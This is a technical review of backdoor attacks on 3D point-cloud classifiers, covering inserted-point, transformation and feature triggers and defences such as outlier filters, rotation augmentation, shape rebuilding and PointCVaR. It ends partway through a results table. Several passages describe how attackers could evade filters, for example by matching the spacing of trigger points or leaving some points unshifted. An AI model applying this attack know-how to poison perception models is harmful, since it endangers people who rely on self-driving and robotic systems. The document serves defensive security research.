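# Detecting and removing backdoors in 3D deep learning models

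## Point clouds, backdoors and the kinds of 3D trigger

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training. It appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model works as expected on all other inputs, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers. Since 2021 they have also built them into 3D deep learning models, the neural networks that self-driving cars, robots and augmented-reality systems use to recognise objects by their shape. *A Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a pedestrian carrying a ball, whom a self-driving car's backdoored classifier mistakes for another car.

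3D deep learning models usually take a point cloud as input. A point cloud is an unordered set of points in space, each with three coordinates and sometimes extra values, such as the intensity of reflected laser light or the direction the surface faces at that point. LiDAR scanners, which measure distance with laser pulses, produce point clouds directly. Software can also produce them by sampling points from the surface of a computer-drawn shape, and most research on 3D backdoors uses clouds made this way.

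### How a network classifies a point cloud

Reordering the points in a point cloud doesn't change the object it represents, so a classifier must give the same answer for all N! orderings of N points. Researchers used to avoid this problem by converting the cloud into a 3D grid of cells or a series of images. In *PointNet*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2016) built a network that takes the points directly.

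PointNet first passes each point, on its own, through a small neural network h. It is the same small network for every point, and it turns the point's coordinates into 1,024 numbers, or features. PointNet then goes through the features one at a time and keeps only the largest value that any point produced. This step, max-pooling, leaves a single list of 1,024 numbers for the whole object, and a few further layers γ turn that list into a score for each class. In symbols:

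f({x₁, …, xₙ}) = γ( max h(xᵢ) )

where the maximum runs over all the points, separately for each feature. A maximum doesn't depend on the order of its arguments, so neither does the output. (The full design also has two auxiliary networks that re-align the coordinates and the features along the way.) The choice of a maximum was partly empirical. On a standard test of 40 object classes, the basic network reached 87.1% accuracy with a maximum and 83.8% with an average. A recurrent network, which reads the points as a sequence, reached 78.5%, and a plain network on a sorted list only 45.0%.

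Max-pooling also means that a few points can determine the output. Qi and colleagues prove that every cloud has a set of critical points, each of which supplies at least one of the maxima, and that removing the other points doesn't change the output. There can be at most as many critical points as there are features. With 1,024 features and 1,024 points per cloud, that limit alone doesn't guarantee that the critical points are few, but one point can supply the maximum for many features, and the critical points the team plotted formed a sparse skeleton of the object. Deleting half of the points lowered accuracy by only 2.4% or 3.8%, depending on how the team chose which ones to keep.

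By the same theorem, adding points leaves the output unchanged as long as none of their feature values exceeds the existing maxima. A point with a higher value on any feature raises that feature's maximum, however many ordinary points surround it. Suppose that no point of a chair gives more than 0.4 on some feature and that one extra point gives 2.0. The pooled value jumps to 2.0, whereas an average over 1,024 points would change by less than 0.002. Whether the jump changes the predicted class depends on what the later layers have learned. PointNet kept more than 80% accuracy when a fifth of the points were outliers, provided that its training data had also included outliers. So a network can learn to ignore stray points, and presumably it can also learn to associate them with a class.

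Two successors to PointNet appear in nearly every experiment on 3D backdoors. *PointNet++* (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2017) added local detail by running small PointNets on overlapping regions of the object, then on groups of those regions, until one description covers the whole object. *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) introduced DGCNN, which links each point to its nearest neighbours and computes features on the links. It redraws the links at every layer so that points with similar features become neighbours even when they are far apart. Both networks still use max pooling.

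### ModelNet40 and ShapeNet

The 40-class test is ModelNet40. It comes from ModelNet, a collection of computer-aided design (CAD) models that Wu, Song and colleagues (2014), in *3D ShapeNets*, assembled to train their own network. ModelNet40 has 12,311 models of mostly man-made things such as chairs, vases and airplanes, 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. ModelNet10 is a ten-class subset. Despite the similar name to *3D ShapeNets*, ShapeNet is a different and far larger collection. *ShapeNet* (2015) reports more than 3,000,000 models, 220,000 of them sorted into 3,135 categories. Backdoor researchers use a small labelled part of it, ShapeNetPart, usually with 12,128 training shapes and 2,874 test shapes in 16 categories.

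The point clouds in both collections cover complete surfaces at an even density, and the objects in ModelNet40 have a consistent orientation. In real scans, the density of points changes with distance, viewing angle and motion. Some papers therefore also use KITTI, a set of LiDAR recordings from streets, from which they cut out single vehicles and people. Most published results on attacks and defences still come from CAD models.

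### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

Training a large network is expensive, so many users send the job to a cloud service or adapt a model that someone else has trained, and they can't see how it was trained. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated this risk by building a backdoored classifier of handwritten digits and then one of U.S. street signs. Each performed well on the samples that a user would check but misclassified inputs that the attacker had marked.

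An attacker doesn't need to run the training. In the attack of Xiang and colleagues, the victim collects training data from many contributors, and the attacker is one of them. The attacker picks a source class and a target class, say chair and toilet. They add the trigger to a few point clouds of chairs, label them "toilet" and submit them. The victim then trains in the normal way, adjusting the network until its errors on the whole training set are small. The easiest way for the network to fit the poisoned samples in that set without misclassifying ordinary chairs is to treat the trigger as a sign of a toilet. The attacker doesn't need to know the network's design, the training settings or the other contributors' data.

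The attack needs very few poisoned samples. For ModelNet40, the team mixed 15 poisoned point clouds with 8,843 clean ones. In three class pairs that they examined more closely, 8 poisoned clouds were enough for the attack to work more than 80% of the time.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class, and clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. An attacker wants a high attack success rate and unchanged clean accuracy, since a visible drop in accuracy would warn the owner. A PointNet that Xiang and colleagues trained on clean ModelNet40 data had 88.5% accuracy. Their backdoored models averaged 88.6% to 88.7% clean accuracy and a 94% to 96% attack success rate.

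Not all the papers measure attack success on the same inputs. Xiang's team tests only objects from the source class. Others, beginning with *PointBA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021), put the trigger on objects of any class and expect the network to predict the target class every time, which is harder for it to learn.

These attacks are poison-label (some papers write "dirty-label"), meaning that the poisoned samples carry false labels, and someone inspecting the training set might notice a chair labelled "toilet". In a clean-label attack every label remains correct, so the attacker can alter only objects that really belong to the target class. This makes the backdoor harder to implant, because a network can recognise a table by its shape without relying on the ball beside it. Li and colleagues made the shape harder to use by rotating each chosen object by up to 25°, searching for the rotation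 that moved its features furthest from those of its own class. They then added the ball. At test time the attacker adds only the ball.

The clean-label version succeeded in 47% to 83% of cases across four architectures and three datasets, compared with at least 97% for the same ball with false labels. On ModelNet10, adding the rotation raised the success rate from 23.8% to 53.8%. The attack was also weaker when the target class was small. Bathtubs make up 2.7% of ModelNet10, which leaves few objects to poison, and with bathtub as the target, only 23.1% of triggered inputs were classified as bathtubs. *Mirage* (2026) has since extended clean-label poisoning to object detection in LiDAR scenes.

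### Inserted points, transformations and features

Triggers go by many names but fall into three kinds according to what they change in the file. Inserted-point triggers add a small group of points. Transformation triggers move existing points. Both are geometric triggers because they consist of shape or position. Feature triggers keep every position unchanged and alter the extra values stored with each point.

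The earliest triggers were inserted points. In March 2021, Li and colleagues presented PointBA-I, which replaces at most 5% of an object's points with a small ball close to the object. Xiang's team followed in April with PCBA, and both groups describe theirs as the first backdoor attack on point clouds. PCBA adds a cluster of 32 points at a position the attacker computes beforehand on their own classifier, so that the cluster already pushes source-class objects slightly towards the target class. The cluster's position mattered more than its shape. When the team tried 50 random positions at the same average distance from the object, all did worse than the computed one, and some were unreliable. *STONE* (Shan, Lian and Wang, November 2025) uses a sphere whose position and size determine which of several target classes the model outputs, so the attacker can choose which wrong class to produce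 at the time of the attack.

The simplest transformation trigger is a rotation. PointBA-O, also from March 2021, turns the object by 10° about one axis. This can work as a trigger because the objects in the usual datasets all have the same orientation. *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, August 2022) introduced IRBA, which deforms the object instead. IRBA picks anchor points spread over the surface and, for each one, makes a copy of the cloud that is rotated and rescaled around that anchor. It then blends the copies so that each point mostly follows its nearest anchors, which bends the shape smoothly but by different amounts in different places.

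*iBA* (Bian, Tian and Liu, March 2024) passes the object through an autoencoder, a network that compresses a shape and then rebuilds it. This one rebuilds every shape by folding a flat grid, which leaves a faint grid-like texture and distortion that act as the trigger. The rebuilt points don't match the originals one-to-one, but the attack still adds no separate object. *Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, March 2025) introduces a more local attack, SPBA. It divides the cloud into 32 patches and shifts the existing points in the 16 where the curvature varies most, because people are least likely to notice a change there.

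The defining case of a feature trigger is SRBA, from *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds* (Ning, Xie and colleagues, December 2024). It adds one constant shift to the reflected intensity, or to the surface directions, of selected points, which leaves a plot of the coordinates unchanged. The attack success rate was above 94% on all six architectures and three datasets tested, but such a trigger can only affect a model that takes those extra values as input.

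Across the three kinds, triggers also differ in whether they make the same change to every object. A ball or a 10° turn is the same for every object. IRBA and iBA each apply a fixed procedure, but the resulting displacement depends on the object's shape, so no two triggered objects show quite the same change. *Information Blackhole* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews most of these families and adapts several of them from classifiers to networks that reconstruct shapes.

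Published success rates are a poor basis for ranking the attacks, because the experiments poisoned different shares of the training set. The share was under 0.2% on ModelNet40 for PCBA, which has to fool only one source class, up to 5% for PointBA and SRBA, and 10% for IRBA and SPBA. This share seems to affect the results. Gao's team reported success rates of 93.2% to 95.7% for IRBA on ModelNet40 across four architectures, while Ning and colleagues got 78.1% to 94.1% with the same attack and architectures at 5% poisoning. Other differences between the two set-ups may explain part of that gap.

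### How point clouds differ from images

*CloudFort* (2024), which proposes a defence for 3D classifiers, notes that research on backdoor defence has mostly dealt with images. Point clouds lack several properties that methods for images can rely on.

The most obvious difference is that images have a pixel grid and point clouds do not. Because each pixel has a fixed position in the grid, an image trigger can be a patch in the bottom right corner, or a faint pattern that the attacker adds to every pixel. In a point cloud, even a patch has to be constructed first. SPBA, for instance, chooses centres that lie far apart and gathers the nearest neighbours of each.

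The points in a cloud also have no fixed order. Row 17 of one file doesn't correspond to row 17 of another, so a trigger can't be found by subtracting a clean cloud from a triggered one line by line. Measuring how far apart two clouds are requires first deciding which points to compare. A common choice is the Chamfer distance, which is based on the distance from each point in either cloud to the nearest point in the other.

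A point's coordinates can be any real numbers, whereas a colour value in an ordinary image file lies between 0 and 255. Researchers usually rescale each object to fit a sphere or cube of fixed size before classification, but this is a convention that the data format doesn't require.

The number of points in a cloud can also change, whereas an image trigger can only overwrite existing pixels. Objects in LiDAR scans differ widely in how many points they have, and Xiang's team kept only KITTI objects with at least 256. The same physical ball also yields different points in each scan, because the laser never hits it in exactly the same places. An attacker who uses a real object therefore can't rely on an exact pattern of points.

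Point clouds are usually preprocessed before they enter a network. PointNet's training procedure samples 1,024 points from each object, rotates the object by a random angle about its vertical axis and adds a little random noise to each point's position. In Xiang's experiments, the victim's software keeps a random 1,024 of 2,048 points, both in training and at test time. If the attacker has inserted five points, the chance that this sampling removes all five is about (1/2)^5, or 3%. People who train image models also crop and flip images, but they don't normally discard half the pixels at random.

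### Where a defender can act

Anyone who holds the training data can search it for poisoned samples before training, or train a network once and then look for samples with unusual internal representations. This requires the complete training set and the means to retrain afterwards, so someone who has only downloaded a finished model can't use this approach. A separate set of trusted clean point clouds helps because it shows what normal samples look like, but some methods don't need one.

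A person who has only the trained model can examine the model itself. Some methods search for a small change to the input that would make the model assign many objects to one class. These methods usually need the model's internal weights and some clean point clouds of each class to test the change on. Repairing a model by further training also requires clean, correctly labelled data, generally more of it.

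The last opportunity to defend comes when an input arrives, when an operator can clean each cloud before classification or test it for suspicious behavior. This stage requires the least access. Outlier removal, which deletes points that a rule marks as not belonging to the object, can run without the model, and a test that compares the model's predictions on altered copies of a cloud only has to query it. Clean clouds are useful mainly for setting thresholds. But the defense must run on every input, and any damage to harmless clouds lowers clean accuracy.

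Which of these options remain open depends on what the attacker controls. Gao and colleagues assume an attacker who only supplies data, so the victim still runs the training and can intervene at every stage. In SPBA, the attacker also controls the training, which leaves the victim with only the finished model and the inputs. Some methods, such as outlier removal, can be used at more than one stage. Shan and colleagues treat it as a step before training, where it can keep the network from learning the trigger. Xiang's team tested it on incoming clouds, when the network already has the backdoor and the filter has to catch the trigger each time it appears.

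## Cleaning and rebuilding the shape before classification

The simplest way to defend a 3D model is to alter each point cloud before the model processes it, so that the trigger disappears but the object stays recognisable. Some methods delete points that look out of place. Others rotate the object or rebuild its surface. Most of these methods are older than 3D backdoors. Engineers use filters to clean up scanner noise and random rotations to help networks generalise. Researchers designed most of the rebuilding methods to counter adversarial noise, which consists of small changes computed separately for each input to fool a model nobody has tampered with.

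### How filters decide which points to delete

Statistical outlier removal (SOR) deletes points that lie unusually far from their neighbours. For each point xᵢ, it finds the k nearest other points and averages the distances to them:

dᵢ = (1/k) Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

where the sum runs over the k nearest neighbours xⱼ. SOR then computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of these averages over the whole cloud, and deletes every point for which

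dᵢ > μ + ασ

The user chooses k and α, and a smaller α makes the filter stricter. Some versions delete a fixed number of points, starting with the largest dᵢ, instead of using a cut-off.

Suppose SOR runs with k = 2 and α = 1 on a cloud of 100 points. Ninety-three points lie on a chair, and each has an average distance of 0.05 to its two nearest neighbours. Six more form a tight ball half a unit from the chair, with an average distance of 0.02. One stray point is 0.60 from its neighbours. The mean of these distances is 0.054 and the standard deviation is 0.055, so the cut-off is 0.109. SOR deletes the stray point but keeps the whole ball, because the points in the ball are close to each other.

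If k is increased to 10, a point in the ball still has only five companions, so its other five neighbours are on the chair, and its average distance rises to (5 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.5)/10 = 0.26. If the chair points now average 0.08 and the stray point 0.62, the cut-off becomes 0.164 and the filter removes the entire ball.

A radius filter counts neighbours instead of measuring distances, deleting any point with fewer than m others within a distance r. With r = 0.1 and m = 4, the six-point ball survives because each of its points has five others close by. Raising m to 6 removes the ball, but it also removes the corners of the chair's seat if the seat is a flat grid with a spacing of 0.05. On that grid, a point in the middle has 12 neighbours within 0.1, a point on the edge has 8 and a point at a corner has only 5. The filter can do more damage in driving scenes, where a distant object may consist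 of only a few points.

Random sampling keeps a random subset of the points, so it rarely removes a whole trigger. If it keeps half, the chance of removing every point in a 32-point ball is about one in four billion. On average half of the ball remains, and because of max-pooling a few points can be enough to activate the backdoor. When Gao and colleagues added random sampling to the training of a PointNet++ on ModelNet10, the ball trigger still succeeded 100% of the time, a 10° rotation 97.3%, and their own local deformation, IRBA, 96.7%.

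### Four trigger shapes against one filter

Xiang and colleagues ran the earliest test of a filter against a 3D backdoor in 2021, with the PCBA attack. They took the filter from DUP-Net, a defence against adversarial noise that Zhou and colleagues published in 2019. DUP-Net filters the point cloud and then uses a network to add new points, but Xiang's team applied only the filter to incoming clouds. They computed each point's average distance to its two nearest neighbours (k = 2) and deleted every point whose average was more than 1.1 standard deviations above or below the mean. The filter can therefore remove tightly packed clusters as well as isolated points.

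They built each attack with four trigger shapes, all at the same position. The first is a sphere of 32 evenly spaced points with a fixed radius of 0.04. The second is 32 random points on a sphere, and the third is 32 random points inside a ball. The fourth is half of a random sphere, which imitates the side of a ball that faces a scanner. For the last three shapes, they adjusted the radius for each object so that the typical spacing of the trigger points matched that of the object's own points.

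The difference is clearest in the attack that makes a sofa look like a monitor. The table gives the attack success rate without and with the filter.

| Trigger shape | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced sphere, fixed radius | 95% → 2% | 91% → 1% | 95% → 2% |
| Random points on a sphere, matched spacing | 95% → 90% | 94% → 86% | 92% → 85% |
| Random points inside a ball, matched spacing | 90% → 87% | 98% → 97% | 97% → 91% |
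| Half sphere, matched spacing | 93% → 84% | 96% → 93% | 87% → 80% |

Across all nine class pairs and three architectures, the shapes with matched spacing kept a success rate of at least 80%. The evenly spaced sphere did much worse on ModelNet40, probably because it was too dense. On PointNet, its success rate dropped to between 2% and 9% when the source object was a sofa, a night stand or a vase, but only to 63% for airplanes. Every cloud in this test had 2,048 points, so the points were further apart on bulky objects than on thin ones, and a small sphere of fixed size stood out more on the bulky objects. On the KITTI street scans, even this sphere kept a success rate of 85% to 97%.

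The number of trigger points also mattered. In three attacks examined more closely, 15 points inside a ball were enough for a success rate above 80% with the filter on. With five points, the attacks lost about half their success. The victim's software had already discarded a random half of the cloud, which leaves fewer than three of the five trigger points 50% of the time. Each remaining trigger point then has at most one other near it, so its second neighbour must be on the object, as in the chair example.

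### Why tests of outlier removal disagree

Later papers describe inserted points as easy to remove. Ning and colleagues write that SOR easily removes the triggers of both PCBA and PointBA-I, the simpler ball attack, although their experiments cover only PointBA-I. Bian and colleagues also call both attacks vulnerable to SOR. However, the published tests used very different filters, often under the same name.

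| Test | Trigger | Filter | Applied to | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | 32 points, matched spacing | k = 2, ±1.1σ | incoming clouds | 87–100% → 80–100% |
| Gao and colleagues | about 10 points | k = 30, delete 100 points | training data | 100% → 17.2% |
| Bian and colleagues | about 20 points | fewer than 50 points within 0.1 | training data | 100% → 0% |
| Ning and colleagues | PointBA-I ball | k = 30, α = 2 | training data | 99.9% → 0.03% |
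| Feng and colleagues | about 31 points | k = 60, α = 0.5 | incoming clouds | 98.9% → 46.5% |
| Shan and colleagues | about 10 points | k = 15 or 20, delete 10 points | training data | about 100% → 15–24% |
| Shan and colleagues | about 10 points | k = 15, delete 8 points | training data | about 100% → about 100% |

The victim's architecture explains little of this. Xiang's results hardly differ between PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN. When Gao's team combined SOR with small random rotations, the ball trigger's success rate fell to between 6% and 30% across four architectures and three datasets, and it was lowest on DGCNN for every dataset. But in Bian's experiments, also on DGCNN, the ball trigger succeeded 100% of the time against the full DUP-Net defence.

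The filter's settings explain much more, most clearly for Shan's STONE attack. One of its spheres makes up 1% of the cloud, or about ten points out of 1,024. Deleting ten points can remove the whole sphere, but deleting eight leaves at least two, which appear to be enough for the attack to work. The 15% to 24% that remains after ten deletions may come from objects with outlying points of their own, which use up some of the deletions. When Shan and colleagues used two spheres, deleting ten points left about half of the trigger, and the attack still succeeded at least 99.8% of the time.

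In Gao's test the filter used 30 neighbours per point and the ball had about ten points, so most of a ball point's neighbours had to be on the object. The filter also deleted 100 points, about ten times as many as the trigger had. Bian's radius filter required each point to have 50 neighbours, and the ball had only about 20 points. That would explain the 0%, but the stated threshold can't be quite right. If 1,024 points cover a surface with an area of 4, which is modest for an object scaled to a cube of side 2, only about eight lie within 0.1 of any given point. A threshold of 50 should therefore have deleted nearly the whole object, yet clean accuracy stayed at 92.6%. The real setting was presumably looser, so this result is weak evidence of how strict a filter has to be.

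The density of the trigger cluster matters mainly when k is small. With k = 2, Xiang's filter compares each trigger point only with others in the cluster, so a trigger with the same point spacing as the object will pass. Matching the spacing should help much less when k = 60, because the neighbours would have to include points on the object. None of these papers tested PCBA's matched triggers against such a filter. An attacker could respond by adding points or moving the cluster closer to the object, so that even 60 neighbours are near.

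Closeness to the object may also be why Feng's filter was only half successful. It used 60 neighbours and a strict cut-off, but the ball had a fixed position, and some of the test objects probably extended close to it. Another possible reason is that Feng's network had already learned the trigger when the filter was applied, so it could react to a few leftover points. We can't separate the two explanations because none of these tests used the same filter at both stages. Feng's paper also reports the same clean accuracy with and without SOR, to two decimal places, for all five attacks. The team probably didn't measure it again with the filter on, so the results don't show how the filter affects clean accuracy.

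Filtering the training data deletes the ball from a poisoned chair but leaves the false label, so the network trains on an ordinary chair labelled "table". In Gao's experiment, SOR reduced clean accuracy from 93.2% to 84.4% when the training set contained ball triggers. With IRBA triggers and the same filter, clean accuracy was almost unchanged at 92.9%. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from the mislabelled samples, not the deleted points. Such a drop is a reason to look for bad labels.

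### Rotating and deforming the training data

Filters do little against transformation triggers, which add no isolated points. In Gao's tests on ModelNet10, the attack success rate after SOR was still 98.6% for the 10° rotation and 97.2% for IRBA. In Feng's tests, it was 97.4% after SOR for the patch-based SPBA. Bian's reconstruction attack, iBA, still had a 98.9% success rate after their radius filter was applied.

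Rotation augmentation is better suited to rotation triggers. During training, the software turns every object by a random angle and keeps its label. If ordinary chairs are often turned by 10° and still labeled "chair", a 10° turn stops being a reliable sign of the target class. Gao and colleagues tested three ranges of random angles against the 10° trigger. The attack success rate was 97.5% with 0° to 10°, 11.7% with 0° to 20° and 3.4% with 0° to 360°.

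With the narrowest range, ordinary objects end up between 0° and 10°. Poisoned objects start at 10° and end up between 10° and 20°, so the network can still tell them apart. With a range of 20°, poisoned objects end up between 10° and 30°, and correctly labelled objects fill half of that interval. With a full circle, both kinds can end up at any angle, so the angle no longer identifies the poisoned ones. Feng's team cut the same trigger's success rate to 7.7%, and Bian's team cut it to 0%, with turns of at most 10°. They may have let objects turn in either direction, which would create the overlap that Gao's narrowest range lacked.

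In Feng's tests, a ball trigger kept a success rate above 98% under rotation, scaling, shifting, random deletion of points and jitter, which adds a little random noise to every coordinate. IRBA and iBA also remain effective against small changes applied one at a time. Bian's team tested seven such changes, including the radius filter, and iBA's success rate never fell below 98.9%.

Larger changes in combination are another matter. Ning and colleagues tested iBA, under its earlier name MirrorAttack, with PointNet on KITTI. They added one operation after another to the training procedure:

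| Operations during training | IRBA | iBA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | 86.1% |
| SOR | 70.8% | 75.4% |
| SOR and rotation up to 20° about one axis | 70.7% | 75.9% |
| The same, plus rotation up to 360° about all axes | 50.3% | 11.1% |
| The same, plus scaling, shifting, random deletion and jitter | 21.6% | 3.8% |

The wide rotation caused most of the drop in iBA's effectiveness. Bian's three-axis rotation had gone only up to 10°, so the two papers don't really contradict each other. iBA had also been weakest on PointNet from the start. Gao's version of this test, with PointNet++ on ModelNet10, reduced IRBA from 98.1% to 47.5%. Feng's team tested SPBA against single operations, with rotations of at most 10°, and jitter reduced it only to 95.0%. Those results can't show whether SPBA would survive the wider combinations.

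In Ning's experiment, wide rotation lowered clean accuracy by five to eight percentage points, whichever attack had poisoned the data. Vehicles and pedestrians have a natural upright position, and a network that has to recognise them upside down loses that information.

A defender who knows the type of attack can apply random deformations of the same kind to the training data. Gao's team tested this defense against IRBA, assuming that the victim knew the attack but not its settings. The attack still succeeded in 55% to 91% of cases, depending on the ranges from which the victim drew the deformations. IRBA has several parameters, so random choices rarely come close to the attacker's combination, whereas a 10° rotation has only one parameter, which is easy to cover.

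The same logic applies to feature triggers. Ning's SRBA attack changes only the extra values stored with each point, so it still succeeded in 99.6% of cases on KITTI after all seven geometric operations were applied together. Ning and colleagues then tried a defence that appears to add the same random amount to these values at every point in a cloud during training. When the attacker had shifted between 200 and 800 of the 1,024 points, the attack still succeeded in 83% to 84% of cases on KITTI. When the attacker had shifted all of them, the rate dropped to 32.9% on KITTI and 39.3% on ModelNet10. Ning and colleagues call the defence ineffective, but this drop fits the pattern of the rotations, because the random amounts reproduce a shift of every point but not a shift of only some. An attacker can therefore get around the defence by leaving some points unchanged.

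### Rebuilding the object

Methods that rebuild the object go further than filters because they replace the points instead of choosing which to keep. Of these methods, backdoor researchers have tested DUP-Net most. Its filter deletes outliers, then a network trained on clean shapes adds points along the remaining surface, for example doubling 1,024 points to 2,048. This step is meant to fill holes and smooth out the small displacements of adversarial noise.

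DUP-Net does little against transformation triggers. In Gao's test on PointNet++, the rotation trigger still succeeded 98.7% of the time and IRBA 98.3%. In Bian's test on DGCNN, iBA's success rate fell from 99.5% to 89.7%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 94.0% to 89.7%. The two tests gave very different results for the ball trigger, which succeeded 14.4% of the time in Gao's and 100% in Bian's. The filter is again the likely reason. Gao's team seems to have put the upsampling network behind their own SOR step, which looks at 30 neighbours. If Bian's team kept DUP-Net's k = 2, a ball of 20 points would have passed the filter easily, and the upsampling network may then have added points to it.

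Bian and colleagues also tried a low-pass filter from research on adversarial attacks. It describes the shape as a sum of coarse and fine waves on a sphere and removes the finest ones, where adversarial noise tends to be. After filtering, the ball trigger still succeeded 99.6% of the time and iBA 88.3%.

IF-Defense, from 2020, was also built for adversarial noise. It deletes outliers, then uses a network to estimate the object's surface by predicting whether any given location in space lies inside or outside the object. Finally, it moves the points onto that surface and spreads them evenly. Diffusion purification has the same purpose but uses a network that has learned to turn random noise into plausible shapes. The defender adds enough noise to the point cloud to mask small manipulations, and the network then removes the noise step by step. There is little evidence on how well either method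 works against backdoors.

Success against adversarial noise may not carry over to backdoors. Adversarial changes are fragile, and a slight disturbance may be enough to break the attack. When Xiang's team computed adversarial points on one network and tried them on a separately trained PointNet++ or DGCNN, the attack succeeded at most 45% of the time, and for many class pairs almost never. But a backdoored network has learned its trigger from many examples, often with random sampling and noise already applied. Rebuilding also preserves the overall shape of the input, so if IRBA has bent a chair, the result will probably be a smoother bent chair.

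Rebuilding a point cloud can leave traces in it, and the iBA attack uses such traces as its trigger. Bian's team found that traces from a diffusion model also work as a trigger against PointNet++ and DGCNN, but not against PointNet. A defender whose purifier resembles the attacker's network could therefore accidentally add the trigger to clean clouds.

Lian and colleagues designed cross-modal object restoration, published in 2025, to counter backdoors. According to Feng and colleagues, the method removes triggers by rebuilding the point cloud with the help of another kind of data. In principle, this addresses the problem of the bent chair, because a photograph that the attacker hasn't touched, for example, would show the chair's true shape. But the defender needs a second source for every object, and a real ball placed next to the chair would appear in the photograph too. Feng's team did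 not test SPBA against this defence.

All of these methods except the plain filters add another trained network, which the defender must also trust. Yang and colleagues showed in 2026 that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a rebuilding network. Theirs reproduced ordinary objects normally but turned objects containing the trigger into a shape of the attacker's choice, such as a monitor. Even a classifier with no backdoor would then correctly classify the rebuilt shape as a monitor.

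## Removing the points that most influence the classifier (PointCVaR)

Outlier filters use only the positions of the points, so they can miss a ball whose points are spaced like the object's. PointCVaR also deletes points, but it chooses them by their influence on the classifier's answer. *PointCVaR* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2024, introduced the method as a general defence against stray and malicious points. Xinke Li and Joey Tianyi Zhou, who worked on PointCVaR, had also helped to design PointBA, and the team used PointBA's ball trigger as their backdoor test.

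PointCVaR processes each point cloud as it reaches the model, which may already contain a backdoor. The defender needs the model's weights because the method uses gradients, but does not need clean samples, training data or retraining.

### The risk of a point

A gradient measures how quickly one quantity changes when another changes slightly. PointCVaR first runs the cloud through the classifier and computes a score S for the result:

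S = −log p + λs

Here p is the probability that the model gives to its own predicted class, and s is the standard deviation of the points' average distances to their neighbours, which is higher when the cloud is uneven. The team set λ to 1. For each point i and each layer l that still has a separate feature list for every point, the method then computes

rᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = ‖∂S / ∂xᵢ⁽ˡ⁾‖

where xᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ is the point's feature list at that layer, and layer 0 is simply its coordinates. The result is large if a small change to the point would change the score a lot. PointCVaR divides these values by the size of the whole layer's gradient, so that no layer dominates, and averages them over the layers. The team calls this average the point risk.

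If a ball has made the model label a chair "toilet", p is the probability of "toilet", and that wrong answer is most sensitive to the points with the highest risk. The method doesn't require knowing that the answer is wrong.

In most clouds, nearly all points have a low risk and a few have a very high one, so the distribution of risk has a long tail. Max-pooling helps explain this, because in PointNet the points that supply none of the maxima get their risk only from the evenness term s.

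Li and colleagues expected added points to make the tail heavier. They compared clean clouds with noisy versions of the same clouds, and the noisy versions had a significantly higher tail risk (p < 0.01). But clean clouds have a long tail too, so a high risk doesn't prove that a point was added.

### Conditional value-at-risk and the sorting shortcut

The team measures the tail with conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which banks use to estimate how bad their worst losses would be. It starts from the value-at-risk, VaR, the smallest risk value that at least a share α of the points don't exceed. CVaR is the average risk in the remaining share, 1 − α. For N points,

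CVaR = min over ζ of [ ζ + (1 / ((1 − α)N)) Σ max(rᵢ − ζ, 0) ]

and setting ζ to the VaR gives the minimum.

Suppose a cloud has ten points with these risks:

0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.40, 0.80

With α = 0.8, the VaR is the eighth value, 0.07. The CVaR is 0.07 + ½ × (0.33 + 0.73) = 0.60, which is the average of the two highest risks.

PointCVaR searches for the deletions that reduce CVaR the most while keeping a fixed share of the points. If it can delete two of the ten points, removing those with values 0.80 and 0.40 leaves 0.07 and 0.06 as the highest values, and the CVaR falls to 0.065. Removing 0.80 and 0.07 instead would leave 0.40 and 0.06, for a CVaR of 0.23. Removing the two lowest values would leave the CVaR unchanged.

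Li and colleagues write this search as a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, but solving one for every cloud is slow. In practice they rank the points by risk and delete the highest. As long as the risks stay fixed, no other choice of the same number of points gives a lower CVaR at any α. The final algorithm doesn't use α. CVaR explains why deleting the riskiest points makes sense, but the defence itself consists of a gradient calculation and a ranking.

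### Why small repeated removals work better

However, each deletion changes the model's output, and with it the risks of the remaining points. Suppose two of the ten points belong to a trigger. One has a risk of 0.80, and the other has a risk of only 0.01 because the first has a slightly higher value on every feature and so supplies all the maxima. The point with a risk of 0.40 is a corner of the chair.

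Deleting two points at once removes the first trigger point and the corner. The second trigger point then supplies the maxima, and the model still predicts "toilet". If the method instead deletes one point and recalculates the risks, the second trigger point has the highest risk, and the method deletes it next.

The multi-step version of PointCVaR keeps 95% of the points but divides the deletions into 20 rounds, computing new gradients each time. For a cloud of 1,024 points, it deletes two or three points per round and 50 to 60 in total. The one-step version keeps 92%, so it deletes about 82 points.

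The team tested both versions on a PointNet with a poison-label backdoor, trained on ModelNet40, and measured how many triggered objects the model classified correctly after the deletions. One step gave 4.7%, five steps 35.8% and twenty steps 85.7%, even though the twenty-step version deleted fewer points than the one-step version. With five steps, each round deletes about ten points. Presumably many of these still belong to the object, while some trigger points remain because their feature values are below the current maxima.

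Other parts of the design mattered less. The twenty-step version still reached 84.2% without the evenness term, so the defense against this trigger relies mainly on the classifier's gradients. Using gradients only at the input coordinates, not at later layers, gave 78.1%.

### Results against the sphere trigger

The experiments used only one backdoor trigger, a small sphere of points at a fixed position. They compared PointCVaR with four other methods for cleaning incoming point clouds: random sampling, a radius filter, statistical outlier removal (SOR) and PointCleanNet, a network trained to recognise noisy points. The table shows PointNet's accuracy on triggered objects, so higher is better.

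| Defence | ModelNet40, poison-label | ModelNet40, clean-label | ShapeNet, poison-label | ShapeNet, clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
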